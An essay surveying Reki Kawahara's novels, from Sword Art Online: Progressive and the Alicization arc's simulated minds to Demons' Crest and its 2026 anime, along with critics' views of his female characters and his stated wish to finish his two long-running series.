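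*Sword Art Online: Progressive* is not fully consistent with the original series. Kawahara had written Kirito as a loner, and the side stories in volume 2 of the original show him wandering the castle without Asuna. Readers of the original also know that both characters will survive to floor 75, where the game ends.

The ten volumes of *Progressive* have taken fourteen years to cover eight floors, with a gap of almost four years between volumes 8 and 9. At that rate, Kawahara would need more than a century to reach floor 75. The series fills in the beginning of the death game, but unless he starts skipping floors, readers are unlikely ever to see most of the long middle that the first novel left empty.

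### Alicization and what follows it

*Alicization*, the arc Kawahara had meant to end the series with, begins when Kirito wakes in a forest in the Underworld, a simulated world, with no memory of how he got there. He meets Eugeo, a boy whose job is to cut down a gigantic tree. Eugeo is one of many artificial minds that a company called Rath is raising there from infancy.

Rath makes these minds by copying those of newborn babies, because a copied adult breaks down on realising that it is a copy. The copied infants grow up in families and villages in the Underworld, where time can run much faster than outside, so Rath can watch whole generations live and die.

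Seijirou Kikuoka, the government official behind the project, wants minds that can operate unmanned weapons so that Japanese soldiers do not have to die. He wants these minds to judge orders for themselves, but the people of the Underworld seem unable to break a law. Alice, a childhood friend of Eugeo, breaks one, which makes her very valuable to Rath and to the armed group that later attacks its research station.

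The characters disagree about whether anyone may use such minds in war. Kirito has lived among them and regards them as people, so he thinks sending them into battle is no better than sending human beings. Kikuoka does not deny that they think and feel, but he values human soldiers' lives more.

*Moon Cradle*, the two-volume side story from the website, followed *Alicization*, and *Unital Ring* came next. In this arc, the online games that Kirito and his friends play suddenly merge into one survival game, and the players lose most of the strength and equipment they have built up. *Unital Ring* is the first completely new arc Kawahara wrote for the series after turning professional, according to Morrissy in *Sword Art Online Author Reki Kawahara Says Female Characters Should Not Be*. Morrissy dates its start to 2017, but the first volume came out in December 2018.

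For almost ten years, every main arc in the paperbacks had begun as a web text. Kawahara had no old draft to revise for *Unital Ring*, which has filled eight volumes so far (21 and 23 to 29; volume 22 is a collection of short stories). The last two volumes took 20 and 22 months to appear, compared with four months when he had a backlog of web texts to revise.

### A shell and a merged world

Kawahara told Hayward in June 2014 that he had not thought about a brand new series, because *Accel World* was not going to end soon. A week later Dengeki Bunko published the first volume of *The Isolator*, another of his old web novels. He had posted it on his own site from 2004 to 2009 under the title *Absolute Solitude*.

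The Isolator is also his only series that is not about a game. Minoru Utsugi was eight when intruders killed his parents and sister while he hid in a cabinet. By the time he is 16, mysterious orbs from space have entered him and a number of other people, giving each a power that reflects their deepest wish. Minoru's power is a shell that nothing can get through. Some of the others use their powers to kill, and he joins a group that hunts them. The fifth volume came out in May 2019. Kawahara has not announced an ending, but no new volume has come out for more than seven years.

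*Demons' Crest* is much closer to what readers expect of him. He conceived it as a webtoon, a comic read by scrolling down on a phone, and was surprised when asked for a novel as well. The webtoon started on 6 November 2022, and the first novel, illustrated by Yukiko Horiguchi, went on sale four days later.

The story is set in 2031. A class of eleven- and twelve-year-olds tests *Actual Magic*, the first massively multiplayer virtual reality role-playing game. The log-out button disappears, as it does in *Sword Art Online*, but most of the children wake up in the real world, where the game has begun to merge with reality. Yuuma finds the adults dead or missing. His twin sister Sawa has grown wings and horns, and the prettiest girl in the class, Sumika, has become a monster and killed another pupil.

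Reviewing the first two volumes of *Demons' Crest* for Anime News Network, Silverman called Kawahara "a one-trick pony" whose trick is the joys and dangers of games that become more than games. The description fits his other series, except *The Isolator*. Silverman also thought he had refined the trick. She liked the horror best and found the books more urgent than his earlier ones, either because he had improved or because the characters are so young. She gave them a B. The review discloses that Kadokawa, Kawahara's publisher, is the majority owner of Anime News Network through a subsidiary, so her complaints probably deserve more trust than her praise.

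Production I.G made the anime of *Demons' Crest*, whose English title is *Devils' Crest*. Prime Video began streaming it at 9 p.m. Japanese time on 6 November 2026, according to *「SAO」川原礫最新作「デモンズ・クレスト」本日よりPrime Videoで配信！Ado楽曲のノンクレOPもお披露目* (仲瀬, 2026). Six episodes were available by 4 December. The series is scheduled to run for about half a year without a break and to start airing on Japanese television on 8 January 2027.

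Jennings (2026), in *Sword Art Online’s Creator Just Dropped A New Anime Worth Watching*, thought *Demons' Crest* could revive isekai, a tired genre in which people find themselves in another world. The article is a first impression, published a week after the anime began, on the day of the third episode. The anime does at least reverse the genre's usual premise, because the other world comes to the children.

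### Books he only supervises

Other authors have written 21 more volumes set in the world of *Sword Art Online*, with their own characters and plots. Kawahara supervises these books but does not write them, so they are not in the count of 77.

Two thirds of the *Sword Art Online* spin-off novels by other writers belong to *Gun Gale Online* by Keiichi Sigsawa, who advised the anime on firearms. The series began in December 2014 and had reached 14 volumes by October 2024. Soichiro Watase wrote three volumes of *Clover's Regret* between 2016 and 2018, and an author with the pen name Y.A has written two of *Gourmet Seekers*. *Mystery Labyrinth*, a murder story by Tenryū Konno, and *Gambler's Honor*, which Ren Sudou published in May 2026, have one volume each.

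### Technology

In 2014, Kawahara told Hayward that he preferred to show technology in a good light and that he did not think of *Sword Art Online* or *Accel World* as science fiction. The second statement is surprising, since he had invented the game in *Accel World* by imagining what real devices might lead to.

Another of his answers may explain it. Asked why stories about heroes in video games had become popular, he said that young heroes had long been ending up in other worlds, and he named *The Neverending Story* and *The Chronicles of Narnia*. On that view, the helmet is a way into another world, like the wardrobe in Narnia. But he also had a science fiction writer's interest in the technology, and told Hayward that he would like to show in more detail how the Neuro Linker had changed society in *Accel World*.

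Kawahara does not seem to have commented publicly on artificial intelligence itself, either in interviews about *Alicization* or in relation to generative AI. It was Sony that described his story as exploring the good and bad effects of AI on humanity.

### The women in the early volumes

The main complaint about the early volumes is that the women exist for Kirito's sake, as the captive Asuna does in *Fairy Dance*. One girl after another becomes fond of him, and few have much to do once their own story is over. Kawahara also relied on scenes of sexual assault to show how evil a villain is in *Fairy Dance*, *Phantom Bullet* and *Alicization*.

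He has conceded most of this criticism. In December 2018, after the anime reached the assault scene in *Alicization*, he apologised to the two actors who voiced the victims. Morrissy reports that he attributed the overuse of assault in his plots to works that influenced him early on, and said he would rather not use rape for catharsis any more.

On 18 January 2019, Dengeki Online published a conversation between Kawahara, the voice actor Ai Kayano and Nio Nakatani, who draws *Bloom Into You*, a manga about love between two girls. Kawahara said that it is wrong to treat female characters as trophies and that a character's gender should not decide their role. He liked the English words "protagonist" and "antagonist" because they apply to anyone. Nakatani said that, to her, "heroine" as used in Japanese means a woman who exists to motivate the hero.

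Nakatani was less critical of the books than Kawahara was. She thought the women already acted for themselves and that dropping the parts where they need rescuing would be enough. Kawahara insisted that he had not been thinking about this when he began, and that he had added more girls around Kirito without planning what they would do. He now wanted to give them more scenes in which they live their own lives, without making Kirito less important.

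He said that comments from people at events abroad changed his mind. He had concluded that he should write with "political correctness" in mind to a degree. Bounding Into Comics' *Sword Art Online Author Reki Kawahara to Write More Politically Correct Stories* attributes this in its headline to "Western Pressure", which is too strong for what Morrissy reports. Readers criticised him and he came to agree with them. He had also regretted Asuna's captivity long before, when he was still writing for his website and had few foreign readers.

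It is clearer what Kawahara intended than whether he succeeded. *Demons' Crest* came out more than three years after the conversation, and Silverman thought he still could not write women. She found the girls to be either stock types, such as a standard mean girl, or perfect and exotic. Sawa is more knowledgeable and practical than the boys, a real change from the captive Asuna, but Silverman counts her among the perfect ones.

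Sumika's storyline is harder to defend. Yuuma's role in the game lets him capture monsters, so he captures her, and in the anime he later summons her to kill another monster for him. He promises to turn her back into a girl, and the story treats her condition as horrible. But he still owns a classmate and can make her fight, which Silverman found uncomfortable. The plot is also odd given that Kawahara had said women should not be trophies.

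### The wish to finish

Kawahara gave an interview to the Japanese site Ranobe no Moto around the release of *Demons' Crest* in late 2022. According to Manga Passion's *Reki Kawahara über Ende von „Sword Art Online“ und „Accel World“*, he said that his original goal was to last at least ten years as an author. Having done that, his new goal was to bring both *Sword Art Online* and *Accel World* to a satisfying end. He could not say how long this would take, but he said it was time to think hard about the finale.

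At that point *Sword Art Online* had 27 volumes and *Accel World* had 26. Four years later, each has two more. Kawahara has published eleven books since the interview, counting the first volume of *Demons' Crest*, but only those four belong to the two series he wanted to finish. Of the other seven, four were *Demons' Crest*, two were *Progressive* and one was *Material*.

He had seen the problem coming. In the afterword to *Demons' Crest* he worried about having too many series going at once.
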